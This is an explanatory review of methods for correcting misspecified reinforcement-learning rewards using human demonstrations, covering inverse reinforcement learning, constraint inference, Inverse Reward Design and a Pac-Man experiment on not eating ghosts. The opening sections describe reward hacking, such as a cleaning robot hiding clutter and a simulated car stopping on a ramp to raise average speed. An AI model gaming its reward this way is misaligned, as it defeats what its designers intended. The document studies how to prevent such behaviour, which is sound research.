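# Correcting misspecified reward functions with human demonstrations: methods and evidence

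## Incomplete rewards and what demonstrations can add

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical score. A designer writes the reward function, the rule that assigns the score, and training searches for behaviour that scores well. The rule rarely covers everything the designer cares about. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising machine behaviour, gives the example of a cleaning robot. Its owner wants everything put where it belongs, but a reward for reducing visible clutter can lead the robot to hide things under tables and in the wrong cabinets.

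A person cleaning the same house would know to avoid such mistakes without being told, and a recording of that person cleaning contains some of the knowledge missing from the written rule. Several types of method use such recordings to correct the reward.

### States, policies and returns

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (where the robot is, what lies around it), a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function r and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and on nothing earlier. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and the return of a trajectory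 is its discounted total of reward:

r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

The expected return of a policy π under a reward r is J_r(π), and an optimal policy for r maximizes J_r(π).

The task reward, also called the proxy, nominal or imperfect reward, is the explicit function the designer supplies. The true reward is the full objective the designer has in mind, which the agent never sees. In experiments, researchers write a true reward themselves, hide it from the agent and use it only for scoring.

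Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, define a task reward as misspecified in an environment when its optimal policy earns less true reward than the best policy could. A task reward can therefore assign entirely different values from the true reward without being misspecified, provided both lead to the same behaviour. The same function can also work in one environment and fail in another. Misspecification shows up as reward hacking, in which the agent scores high on the task reward while doing badly on the true one.

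### How a reward goes wrong

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort the errors into three kinds and illustrate them with traffic. Suppose a city wants short commutes and, to cut carbon emissions, gentle acceleration. A reward that includes both but gives acceleration too little weight is an example of misweighting. A reward that tracks average vehicle speed instead of average commute time measures the right concept with the wrong quantity, which they call an ontological error. If the city monitors speed only on highways because monitoring every road costs too much, the reward's scope is too narrow, and optimising it pushes congestion onto local streets.

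Rewarding average speed can lengthen commutes, even though fast traffic and short commutes usually go together. In a simulated highway merge, the larger policy networks learned to stop the car they controlled on the on-ramp. The many cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down for it, so average speed rose, but the average commute also grew longer because the stopped car made no progress.

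Pan and colleagues built nine misspecified rewards across four simulated environments. Five led to a drop in true reward and four did not, but a designer cannot easily tell whether a misspecified reward will do harm. Reward hacking occurred even when the misspecified and true rewards had a strong positive correlation, and more capable agents tended to earn more misspecified reward and less true reward.

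A designer can also leave out a consideration. Pan and colleagues classify one such case, a pandemic-policy reward that ignores political cost, as an ontological error, though one could equally say that the reward gives political cost a weight of zero. Demonstrations look most useful for correcting omissions like this, because a competent person's behaviour can reveal a consideration that nobody thought to write down.

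### A flower bed with several explanations

Suppose a delivery robot in a garden earns 10 for reaching its goal and loses 1 for every step, with no discounting. The route through a flower bed takes 3 steps, for a return of 7, while the route round it takes 5 steps, for a return of 5, so an agent that optimises this reward will go through the flowers.

The designer now records a person running the same errand, and the person goes round. The recording is a demonstration, a sequence of states and actions from a person or program doing the task acceptably. Papers often call the demonstrator an expert, who may well be a trained program that already optimises the true reward. Such a program's demonstrations are easier to learn from than a person's.

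Several explanations could account for the 2 points of return the person gave up. Entering the flower bed may be banned, however much reward lies on the other side, which leaves the 5-step route as the best one. Crossing the bed may instead carry a penalty p. The short route then returns 7 − p, which is less than the long route's 5 for any p above 2. A bonus of more than 2 for the long route would fit too. So would a ban on everything the demonstrator did not do, because it leaves only the recorded path. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call that last kind of answer a trivial solution.

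All these repairs produce the same behaviour in this garden, but different behaviour once the garden changes. Suppose a van blocks the path the person took, and the only other way round takes 9 steps over ground the person never touched. The return for going round is now 1.

- With the flower bed banned, the robot takes the 9-step route.
- With a penalty of 3, the short route returns 4 and the robot tramples the flowers. With a penalty of 8 it would return −1, and the robot would go round.
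- With everything undemonstrated banned, the robot has no permitted route and never delivers.

Liu and colleagues use a similar two-path example to distinguish bans from penalties. A ban holds whatever the other rewards are, while the effect of a penalty depends on them. A ban is not necessarily the better guess, because most people would step across a flower bed to avoid a detour of several hundred paces, and an absolute ban would forbid this.

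### Why more recordings may not settle it

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function that would make the demonstrations optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and named degeneracy as a key issue, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal. The set includes a reward of zero everywhere, since every policy is optimal under it.

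A thousand more demonstrations of walking round the same bed would still show only that the penalty is above 2. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises how much of the reward remains undetermined even with unlimited data. If two reward functions induce the same behaviour, no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. Potential shaping is one family of changes that demonstrations cannot reveal. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function over states. Along a trajectory, these additions cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state, so the ranking of policies does not change.

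Trajectories from an optimal demonstrator leave much more of the reward undetermined than that, especially in states the demonstrator never enters. The reward in those states can take nearly any value that doesn't make entering them worthwhile. The flower bed is one such state, so the recording sets a minimum for the penalty but no maximum.

Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the designer only wants an optimal policy for the environment where she made the recordings, but it matters when the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of data sources, a reward learned under one set of transition probabilities can be essentially arbitrary wherever those probabilities differ in the new environment. The proof relies on rewards that depend on the next state as well as the current state and action, so it does not cover every formulation. It also assumes infinite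 data and a demonstrator whose behavior exactly matches the learning algorithm's model. Real recordings meet neither assumption, which will usually make the ambiguity worse.

Varied demonstrations can resolve ambiguity that repeated ones leave in place. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed this for problems with entropy regularisation, in which the objective includes a bonus for random behaviour. The demonstrations must be of the same reward, under either two different discount factors or sufficiently different environments. In the flower bed example, a second garden might have a way round that takes 15 steps and returns −5. If the same person walks through the flowers there, the penalty must be below 12, which rules out an absolute ban.

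A robot could also ask for the missing evidence. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) observe that features a person consistently cares about vary little between demonstrations, while underspecified features vary widely. Their system describes the uncertain features in plain language and requests demonstrations that address them. It recovered the reward significantly better with these requests than with random ones.

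### Constraint, correction or closeness

Most methods fix the form of the reward correction in advance rather than trying to remove the ambiguity. In practice, they use one of three forms.

**Inferring a constraint.** Here the algorithm looks for a cost function c, which charges certain states or actions, and keeps the total charge under a threshold ε. Finding the best policy within such a limit is constrained reinforcement learning:

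maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ ε

A threshold of zero bans violations outright, while a higher threshold allows occasional violations as long as the average cost stays low. A common way to solve the problem is to maximise J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − ε), where λ is a Lagrange multiplier. During training, the algorithm raises λ while the policy's cost is above the threshold and lowers it while the cost is below. If crossing the flower bed has a cost of 1 and the threshold is close to zero, λ rises until it passes 2, at which point the route round the bed scores higher than crossing it.

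So within a single garden, a constraint works much like a penalty. In the next garden, a penalty method keeps the old λ, while a constraint method keeps c and ε and finds a new λ, which would have to exceed 6 with the van in the way.

Inverse constraint learning reverses this process to infer the constraint c from demonstrations. The algorithm trains the best policy it can under its current constraint, compares that policy with the demonstrations, restricts what the policy does but the demonstrator avoids, and repeats until the two match. To avoid the trivial solution, it prefers the smallest constraint that explains the data, since an overly broad one can make an agent safe but useless.

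The comparison often relies on the occupancy measure, the share of discounted time a policy spends in each pair of state and action:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × the sum over t of γᵗ × P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Suppose one of the three steps on the short route through the garden lands in the bed. Ignoring discounting, the crossing policy then spends a third of its steps in the bed, while the demonstrator spends none there. The occupancy measure is also mathematically convenient because a policy's expected cost is a weighted sum of the measure's entries, so a limit on cost becomes a linear condition.

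**Learning a correction term.** Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that one can always write the true reward as the task reward plus some function g. The hope is that g is much simpler than the whole reward, perhaps zero almost everywhere and −3 on the flowers. With demonstrations, the algorithm looks for a g that makes the demonstrated behaviour optimal. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead fit g to human judgements about which of two trajectories is better. When the task reward ranks a pair wrongly, their algorithm can raise the reward of the better trajectory or lower that of the worse one, which is the same choice as in the flower bed example. It leans towards lowering, on the grounds that most known cases of reward hacking come from rewards that are too generous.

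**Staying close to demonstrated behaviour.** This approach makes no attempt to explain the detour. The designer obtains a reference policy of acceptable behaviour, often by imitating the demonstrations, and trains the agent to maximise

J_r(π) − β D(π, π_ref)

where D measures how far the agent's policy π departs from the reference policy π_ref, and β sets how much departures count. A common choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Suppose the imitated policy is slightly sloppy and crosses the flower bed one time in twenty. Applying the divergence to that one choice of route, with β = 1, the best policy crosses 28 per cent of the time. With β = 2 it crosses about 13 per cent of the time, and with β = 0.5 about 74 per cent. If the reference policy never crosses at all, the divergence for crossing is infinite,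 and the method amounts to a ban on everything undemonstrated. At no setting does the agent acquire any information about flowers. All the protection comes from β and from the quality of the reference policy.

### Why not simply imitate

If the demonstrator's behaviour is acceptable, the designer could discard the task reward and copy that behaviour. The simplest way is behaviour cloning, which trains a model on the recordings to predict the demonstrator's action from the state. Its best-known weakness is compounding error. A small mistake takes the agent to a state slightly off the demonstrated path, where its predictions are worse, so the next mistake is larger.

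How serious this is depends on the task. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) studied control problems with continuous actions, such as forces. They prove that in some stable systems with smooth, deterministic demonstrators, any similarly smooth and deterministic imitator makes larger errors in use than on the recordings, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. More complex imitators, such as ones that commit to several actions at a time, can avoid this growth, and so can ordinary cloning when the demonstrations are spread widely enough.

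*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that, with a suitable training loss, the number of demonstrations needed for cloning does not have to grow with the length of the task. The conditions for this result include bounds on the total payoff and on the complexity of the policies considered. Simchowitz and colleagues reply that such guarantees require matching the demonstrator in a very strict sense, which is feasible for discrete choices such as words but not for continuous ones. Cloning therefore seems better justified for language models than for robot arms.

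Copied behaviour also transfers poorly to new environments. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argues that even a slight change in the environment, such as a different noise level, is likely to make a copied policy unusable, while a reward function still applies or needs only to be extended to the new states. This argument is convincing when the designer knows the reward. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues seriously limits it when the reward is inferred from demonstrations, which is a reason to infer as little of the reward as possible.

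Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) make roughly this argument in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They observe that most objectives combine a task to do with a list of things not to do along the way. The task is often easy to write as a reward, but the list is hard to specify, so they keep the written reward and learn the constraints from demonstrations. In their example, a lion sits on the shorter of two bridges in the real world but is missing from the simulator. An agent that sees the demonstrator take the longer bridge can infer that the shorter one is off limits without knowing anything about lions.

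The inference works only because the agent has a task reward to compare against. The agent can use it to measure how much reward a person gave up by walking around a flower bed, and that loss points to what the task reward is missing. Without a task reward, the agent could not tell that the person had taken a detour.

With this arrangement, errors in the task reward carry over into the correction. If the designer doesn't mind extra steps, both routes are worth 10, and the person may have chosen the longer one for no reason. A constraint learner would still learn to avoid the flowers.

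### Reading the written reward as evidence

The task reward is itself something a person did, and one can draw inferences from it as one would from a demonstration. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, imagine an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward for a robot that she expects to cross grass and dirt. She never considers lava, so the value her reward assigns to lava is an accident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward as an observation about what Alice wants, made with a particular training environment in mind. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour there:

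P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true return, in the training environment, of the behaviour the written reward produces)

In this formula, β represents how good the designer is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability distribution over true rewards. In a world without lava, a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it lead to identical behaviour, so both remain plausible. A robot that plans for the worst plausible case therefore keeps away from lava. Similarly, if Alice tested the delivery robot in a bare yard, her reward carries no information about flowers, but if she tested it among flower beds and was content with its behaviour, the missing flower term is evidence that she does not mind.

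One of their approximations turns the written reward into demonstrations. It computes the behaviour the reward produces in the training environment, treats that behaviour as if a person had demonstrated it β times, and runs inverse reinforcement learning on those demonstrations.

In small grid worlds, the method avoided lava much more reliably than an agent that took the reward literally. It did less well when the reward depended on the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target. The experimenters supplied the written rewards themselves, so the tests do not show how well the model fits the mistakes real designers make. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea to a designer who writes a separate reward for each of several environments. Its method combines these rewards by treating each as a separate observation of one true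 reward.

The main drawback, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, is that a robot that avoids everything its designer failed to consider will also avoid unexpected benefits, such as a pot of gold. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will solve this problem, and they regard learning from written rewards and learning from demonstrations as complementary.

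## Pac-Man and the ghosts it should not eat

In the arcade game Pac-Man, eating ghosts earns points. In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) added a rule against eating them. They kept the game's score as the task reward, so the agent could learn the rule only from recordings of games in which the player tried to avoid eating ghosts.

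Pac-Man moves through a maze eating dots while two ghosts wander around. It earns 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 1 point with each step. Running into an active ghost ends the game with a 500-point penalty. The maze also holds two capsules. For 40 frames after Pac-Man eats a capsule, the ghosts are "scared" and move at half speed, and Pac-Man earns 200 points for each ghost it eats.

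There are 97 dots, and Pac-Man can eat each ghost at most twice, so the score cannot exceed 2170. Without eating ghosts, it cannot exceed 1370. Obeying the rule can therefore mean giving up as many as 800 points, just as walking round the flower bed means giving up some reward.

### One policy for the rule, another for the score

Noothigattu and colleagues used a program as the demonstrator, though they would have preferred human players. They trained it on the game score plus a reward of −1000 for each ghost eaten, so each ghost gave it a net reward of −800. To imitate human error, they had it act at random 3 per cent of the time, and they recorded 100 demonstrations. They point out that nobody could train such a demonstrator in a real application, because that requires writing down the rule the demonstrations are meant to convey.

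They then ran inverse reinforcement learning on the recordings. The algorithm, which Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004, treats the reward as a weighted sum of chosen features. It searches for weights whose best policy accumulates those features at the same discounted rate as the demonstrator. The four features were dots eaten, winning, ghosts eaten and losing. Noothigattu and colleagues rescaled the resulting weights to roughly the overall size of the game's own. The last row below shows the approximate rescaled weights.

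| Reward | Dot | Win | Ghost eaten | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game score | 10 | 500 | 200 | −500 |
| Demonstrator's reward | 10 | 500 | −800 | −500 |
| Learned reward | 2.7 | 53 | −930 | −225 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning on the learned reward produced a "constraint policy". Over 100 games, it averaged 1268.52 points and ate 0.03 ghosts per game, or about three in total. Reinforcement learning on the unmodified game score produced a "reward policy", which averaged 1675.86 points and scored 2144 in its best game.

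The learned reward correctly penalizes eating ghosts, but it undervalues winning. Suppose Pac-Man can escape an active ghost only by eating a scared one. Under the demonstrator's reward, eating the ghost carries a penalty of 800, while losing the game carries a penalty of 500 and forfeits the 500 for winning, so Pac-Man should eat the ghost if it expects to win. Under the learned reward, eating the ghost carries a penalty of 930, while losing lowers the total reward by at most about 540, even with every dot still in the maze, so the best policy is to lose. (These sums ignore discounting.) The recordings contain little evidence about this dilemma because it rarely comes up, since a capsule scares both ghosts at once. This is the ambiguity that Skalse and colleagues describe, and it occurs here even though the reward has only four numbers to learn.

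The choice of features also made the task easier. The features are the four events that the game's score depends on, including "ghosts eaten", so the algorithm only had to learn whether eating ghosts was good or bad and by how much. Noothigattu and colleagues list learning without hand-made features as future work.

### How the bandit chooses

The constraint policy could play the whole game alone, but Noothigattu and colleagues give several reasons to combine it with the reward-maximizing policy. Demonstrators may know what to avoid without being good at scoring, and demonstrations may be too costly or dangerous to collect in some parts of a domain. An agent that mixes the two policies might also find ways to score that no demonstrator thought of.

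A contextual bandit algorithm mixes the two policies by picking one at every step of the game. A bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly between options whose payoffs it can discover only by trying them, and a contextual one also receives some information before each choice. Here that information is a constant and the distance from Pac-Man to the nearest scared ghost.

For each policy, the algorithm keeps an uncertain estimate of how the payoff depends on the context. At each step it draws a plausible value at random from each estimate, plays the policy with the higher predicted payoff, observes the result and updates. The randomness ensures that it sometimes tries a policy it is unsure about. This procedure is known as Thompson sampling. The payoff is

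λ × (r_C + γV_C) + (1 − λ) × (r_R + γV_R)

where r_C is the learned reward for the step and r_R is the game score for it. V_C and V_R are the future returns that the constraint policy and the reward policy would each collect from the next state, measured by their own rewards. Including them stops the algorithm from judging a move only by its immediate effect. The designer sets λ. At 0 the bandit always plays the reward policy, and at 1 it always plays the constraint policy.

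Noothigattu and colleagues trained the bandit for 100 games at each setting of λ and tested it on 100 more. They found an abrupt threshold:

- At λ = 0, the reward policy plays alone, with its average of 1675.86 points.
- Up to λ = 0.215, the agent eats as many ghosts as it can.
- Above λ = 0.22, it eats almost none.
- At λ = 1, the constraint policy plays alone, with 1268.52 points and 0.03 ghosts per game.

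A rough calculation gives roughly the right threshold. Eating one ghost adds 200(1 − λ) − 930λ to the immediate payoff, which is zero at λ ≈ 0.18. The terms for future returns presumably account for the remaining difference. The threshold also depends on how one scales the learned reward. If Noothigattu and colleagues had made it half as large, the same calculation would give 0.30. A designer therefore has to find a good λ by trial. She can do that easily by counting ghosts, but only if she already knows that ghosts are the problem. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that future work might learn λ from demonstrations too.

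At moderate settings above the threshold, the bandit learned to play the reward policy until Pac-Man eats a capsule, switch to the constraint policy while any ghost is scared, and then switch back. This makes sense because Pac-Man can break the rule only while a ghost is scared. But the bandit could observe nothing about the game except the distance to a scared ghost, so it had little else to learn. Noothigattu and colleagues say they limited what it could observe in order to show this behaviour.

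### What the ghost count is worth

The agent ate 0.03 ghosts per game, but other agents come close in the same maze, so the low figure may not be strong evidence that the agent learned the rule. In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) wrote the rule in a formal logic of obligations and attached a "supervisor" that blocks any move that might eat a ghost. They also trained an agent that could not tell scared ghosts from active ones and so avoided both.

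| Agent | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|
| Noothigattu and colleagues: constraint policy | 1268.52 | 0.03 |
| Neufeld and colleagues: score only | 1607.6 | 1.74 |
| Same agent with the supervisor | 1209.86 | 0.04 |
| Agent that avoids all ghosts, no supervisor | 1208.11 | 0.07 |

The last agent had no information about the rule, yet it ate only about one ghost every fifteen games. A low count in this maze is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned what the demonstrations were meant to teach. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) notes that two scared ghosts can corner Pac-Man and leave it no move except to eat one, so a count of zero may be out of reach.

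Neufeld and colleagues object that the bandit method leaves the rule partly implicit and does not justify its choices. An observer can see which policy is playing at each step, but not why that policy chooses a particular move. Their alternative needs someone to state the rule, and where someone can, the test is now close to solved. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) combined a written rule with penalties in deep reinforcement learning, using a smaller maze. Their agents ate fewer than 0.01 ghosts per game, compared with about 3.7 without the rule.

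The bandit method also leaves the task reward unchanged. The game still gives 200 points for eating a ghost, and the agent avoids ghosts only because another policy takes over at the right moments. Inverse reinforcement learning recovered a whole new reward on its own scale, so subtracting the game score from it would not yield a correction term. The difference would include a penalty of about 450 for winning and a bonus of about 275 for losing.

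Noothigattu and colleagues considered combining the rewards and training one agent on the mixture. With λ at 0.4, the mixed reward would be about −250 for eating a ghost and about +7 for a dot, which would be a usable correction. They chose to combine policies instead for interpretability. This probably wastes some effort, since the reward policy heads for capsules in order to eat ghosts, which the constraint policy then avoids.

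### Penalties that can move to another grid

Two members of the Pac-Man team, Nicholas Mattei and Francesca Rossi, later worked on a method that does yield a separate correction. In *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022) learn soft constraints, which are penalties proportional to the severity of a violation. They observe that the Pac-Man method provides no way to extract the constraint and transfer it, and that it does not necessarily optimise the score and compliance with the rule together.

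The method keeps the known task reward fixed and subtracts a learned penalty from it. The penalty is a weighted sum of features such as the agent's square, its action and the square's colour. The method assumes that a demonstrator's probability of taking a trajectory rises exponentially with the trajectory's total reward, and it adjusts the penalties to make the recorded trajectories as likely as possible. If the current model predicts more visits to blue squares than the demonstrator makes, the penalty on blue goes up. Because the task reward stays fixed, the penalties are in the same units as the reward.

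Glazier and colleagues tested this on small grids with a penalty of 4 for each sideways or vertical move, a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 50 for breaking a constraint. With a suitable cut-off, the method almost never reported a constraint that did not exist. Its results on outright bans roughly matched those of maximum likelihood constraint inference, an earlier method for finding forbidden states and actions. They did not score it on constraints it missed, arguing that demonstrations may contain no information about squares far from any reasonable route.

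They also tested whether penalties learned on one grid would help on another. They learned the penalties from 50 demonstrations, then changed the start, the goal and the positions of the coloured and forbidden squares. In 50 repetitions, an agent that began with the old penalties learned faster and earned more reward than one that began without them. Both agents received 50 new demonstrations on the changed grid, so the test shows that old penalties are a useful starting point, but not whether they would have been enough alone.

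### Trading the rule against the task as people do

People sometimes break a rule when the drawbacks of obeying it are too great. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper by the same group, tries to model how they decide. It replaces the bandit with multi-alternative decision field theory, a psychological model of choice in which a person attends to one consideration at a time. At each moment, the person compares every option with the average of the others on that consideration and adds the difference to a running preference for that option. Preference for one option also lowers preference for similar ones. The agent's two considerations are a policy for the task alone and a policy for the task with the learned penalties, and the designer sets how often the agent attends to each.

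The model can reproduce choices that a weighted average of the two policies cannot. Suppose the task policy gives three actions probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the constraint policy gives them 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. People tend to choose the middle action, which psychologists call the compromise effect. Any weighted average gives the middle action exactly 1/3 and splits the remaining 2/3 between the other two, so the middle action is never the single most likely choice.

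On 100 random grids, the agent with the psychological model took shorter paths and violated fewer constraints than the agent that used a weighted average. The 200 demonstrations per grid came from a program that was optimal for the true reward, so they contained no human quirks for the agent to learn. The claim that the trade-offs are human-like therefore depends on earlier psychological research, and Glazier and colleagues left experiments with people to future work.

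### Whether the policy is ethical

Noothigattu and colleagues titled a 2019 version of their work *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration*. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) dispute that description in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*. Metanormative theory is the branch of philosophy that studies what notions such as "right", "good" and "reason" have in common across domains such as morality and self-interest.

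Knoks and Slavkovik argue that calling an action right presupposes a standard. In reinforcement learning, a reward function can supply that standard, and the game score can represent Pac-Man's self-interest. Morality sometimes conflicts with self-interest, so it needs its own reward function. The learned reward function does not meet this requirement because it rewards eating dots and winning as well as penalising eating ghosts. They therefore conclude that there is no principled basis for calling the resulting behaviour moral. They prefer designs with a separate reward function for each value, though they do not regard their criterion as decisive.

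Noothigattu and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. They could answer that the 2018 paper claims less than the later title, since it lists regulations and business guidelines among the possible sources of constraints. Knoks and Slavkovik acknowledge that the 2018 paper never calls the constraint policy ethical, but they think it implies this.

The mixing they object to is also avoidable. The demonstrator's own reward had a separate term of −1000 per ghost eaten, and a method like that of Glazier and colleagues, which subtracts a penalty from a known score, could in principle recover that term separately. A person would still need to interpret the recovered penalty, because it would capture whatever the designer left out. For example, a learned penalty for entering blue squares could reflect either a moral prohibition or a puddle.

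## Inferring forbidden states in grid worlds and simulated robots

Glazier and colleagues compared their penalties with maximum likelihood constraint inference, which infers outright bans. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) start with a known task reward and a model of the environment with no bans, then search for the bans that would make the recorded behaviour most likely.

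A constraint can forbid a state, an action or a feature, such as the colour of a square. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a general car model that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². On a particular road, the law may forbid speeds above 100 km/h, and a particular engine may be unable to accelerate faster than 4 m/s². The car never exceeds either limit in the recordings, so the method could infer both as constraints but could not distinguish the legal limit from the mechanical one.

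### The maximum entropy model of a demonstrator

People don't always take the best route, so the method needs some account of how far they stray from it. It uses the maximum entropy model, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. In a deterministic environment, where each action has only one possible outcome, the model gives a trajectory ξ with total reward R(ξ) the probability

P(ξ) = exp(β R(ξ)) / Z

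Z is the sum of exp(β R) over all feasible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β describes how closely the demonstrator follows the reward. At β = 0, all feasible trajectories are equally likely, and as β grows, the one with the highest reward gets nearly all the probability. With β = 1, each extra point of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. The name refers to entropy, a measure of randomness. Many distributions over trajectories could match the average features of a set of demonstrations, and this model is the most random of them, so it adds the fewest assumptions beyond the data.

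A ban removes every trajectory that breaks it. The remaining trajectories keep their odds relative to one another, but each becomes more likely because Z is now a smaller sum. If C is a set of bans and Z(C) is the sum over the trajectories that respect it, the probability of N independent demonstrations is

P(demonstrations | C) = [product over the demonstrations of exp(β R(ξ))] / Z(C)ᴺ

provided that none of them breaks C. If even one does, the probability is zero. The top of the fraction depends only on the task reward and the recordings, and both are fixed. The best set of bans is therefore the one that makes Z(C) as small as possible without excluding a demonstration. It removes as much as it can of the behaviour that the model predicts and the demonstrator never showed.

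Suppose the delivery robot's garden has four routes. As before, arriving adds 10 to the reward, each step subtracts 1, and β is 1. The person takes the path.

| Route | Return | Probability with no bans | With the flower bed banned | With the lawn banned too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower bed, 3 steps | 7 | 66.4% | – | – |
| Lawn, 4 steps | 6 | 24.4% | 72.7% | – |
| Path, 5 steps (demonstrated) | 5 | 9.0% | 26.8% | 98.2% |
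| Behind the shed, 9 steps | 1 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.8% |

The exponentials are about 1097, 403, 148 and 3, so Z starts at about 1651 and the path has probability 148/1651, or 9 per cent. Banning the flower bed removes two thirds of the total probability, more than any other permissible ban would, so the algorithm chooses it first. Z falls to about 555. The algorithm then bans the lawn, which lowers Z to 151 and raises the path's probability to 98 per cent.

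An earlier method by Glen Chou and colleagues also sampled routes that would have earned more reward than the demonstrated one, and inferred that a constraint must lie somewhere along them. Scobee and Sastry point out that it provided no way to rank the possible constraints. The maximum entropy model ranks constraints on states, actions and features on the same scale.

### When to stop adding bans

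If the algorithm could forbid any combination of states and actions, it would score best with the trivial solution of forbidding everything undemonstrated. Scobee and Sastry therefore limit the candidates to single states, single actions and single features, and add them one at a time. For each candidate, they calculate the share of trajectories that would include it, so a trajectory that lingers in a square counts only once.

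Adding the best candidate at each step does not always produce the best set of bans. Finding the best set is a version of the maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard, so an exact search quickly becomes impractical. But after two bans, the step-by-step approach is guaranteed to have removed at least 75 per cent of the probability that the best possible pair would remove. The guaranteed share falls as the number of bans grows, but never below about 63 per cent.

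The algorithm stops when another ban would barely improve the fit, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the recorded trajectories and the model's predictions. In the garden, banning the flower bed reduces the divergence by 1.09, and banning the lawn reduces it by another 1.30. Banning the ground behind the shed would reduce it by only 0.02. With a stopping threshold of 0.1, the value Scobee and Sastry settled on, the algorithm stops after banning the flower bed and the lawn.

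The ban on the lawn may well be a mistake. According to the model, someone who did not mind walking on grass would still take the path 27 per cent of the time if the flower bed were off limits. Ten recordings of the person taking the path would be much better evidence than one, because the chance of someone who did not mind the grass taking the path all ten times is about two in a million. If the person crossed the lawn even once, the algorithm could no longer ban it.

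The stopping rule does not account for this difference. The divergence depends on the proportion of recordings that follow each route, not on the number of recordings, so the lawn ban appears to improve the fit by 1.30 whether the person took the path once or ten times in a row. Scobee and Sastry chose this measure because the raw probability of a set of recordings shrinks as the set grows, which makes it awkward to use in a stopping rule. But their choice leaves the algorithm prone to inferring false bans when it has little data.

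### Tests on a grid and on people walking

Scobee and Sastry tested the method on a 9-by-9 grid. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner, can move to any of the eight neighbouring squares, and receives more reward for a shorter route to the bottom-right corner. Some squares carry a green or a blue feature. The true environment contained all three kinds of ban, but the algorithm's starting model contained none.

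The 100 demonstrations came from a simulation that followed the maximum entropy model exactly, with the true bans in place. The experiment therefore tests the search for bans under ideal conditions, but provides little evidence about whether the model describes real demonstrators. The algorithm inferred bans on a feature, then an action, then individual states, all of which agreed with the true bans. It missed a ban on diagonal moves up and to the left, which an agent heading for the bottom-right corner would almost never make anyway. Missing this ban does no harm on this task, but it would matter for an agent going from the bottom right to the top left.

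The researchers also varied the number of demonstrations and the stopping threshold, drawing ten new sets of demonstrations for each combination. They counted an inferred ban as a false positive if it did not exist in the true environment. The share of false positives fell with more demonstrations and rose with a lower threshold, which let the algorithm run for longer. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predictions could match the demonstrations very closely even though many of the bans were false. A close fit to a few demonstrations is therefore poor evidence that the inferred bans are real. A threshold of 0.1 gave few false positives once there were enough demonstrations.

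In the other experiment, sixteen volunteers walked from a fixed start to a fixed goal around an obstacle on the floor, and Scobee and Sastry converted their movements into steps on a grid of one-foot squares. They obtained the task reward by running inverse reinforcement learning on recordings of people crossing the same floor without the obstacle, rather than writing it by hand. The resulting reward was based on distance. Any bans the algorithm then found would represent what had changed since the floor was empty.

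The algorithm found the obstacle in the middle of the floor. It banned only some of the squares the obstacle covered, but those bans made the other covered squares unlikely to be visited. It also banned three squares where there was no obstacle. A lower threshold would have banned the missing squares, but probably more obstacle-free squares too. The result is encouraging given the method's simple model of human error, though walking around an object on the floor is a very clear case of avoidance. The experiment ended with the map of banned squares, so it does not show how well a robot would behave if it used them.

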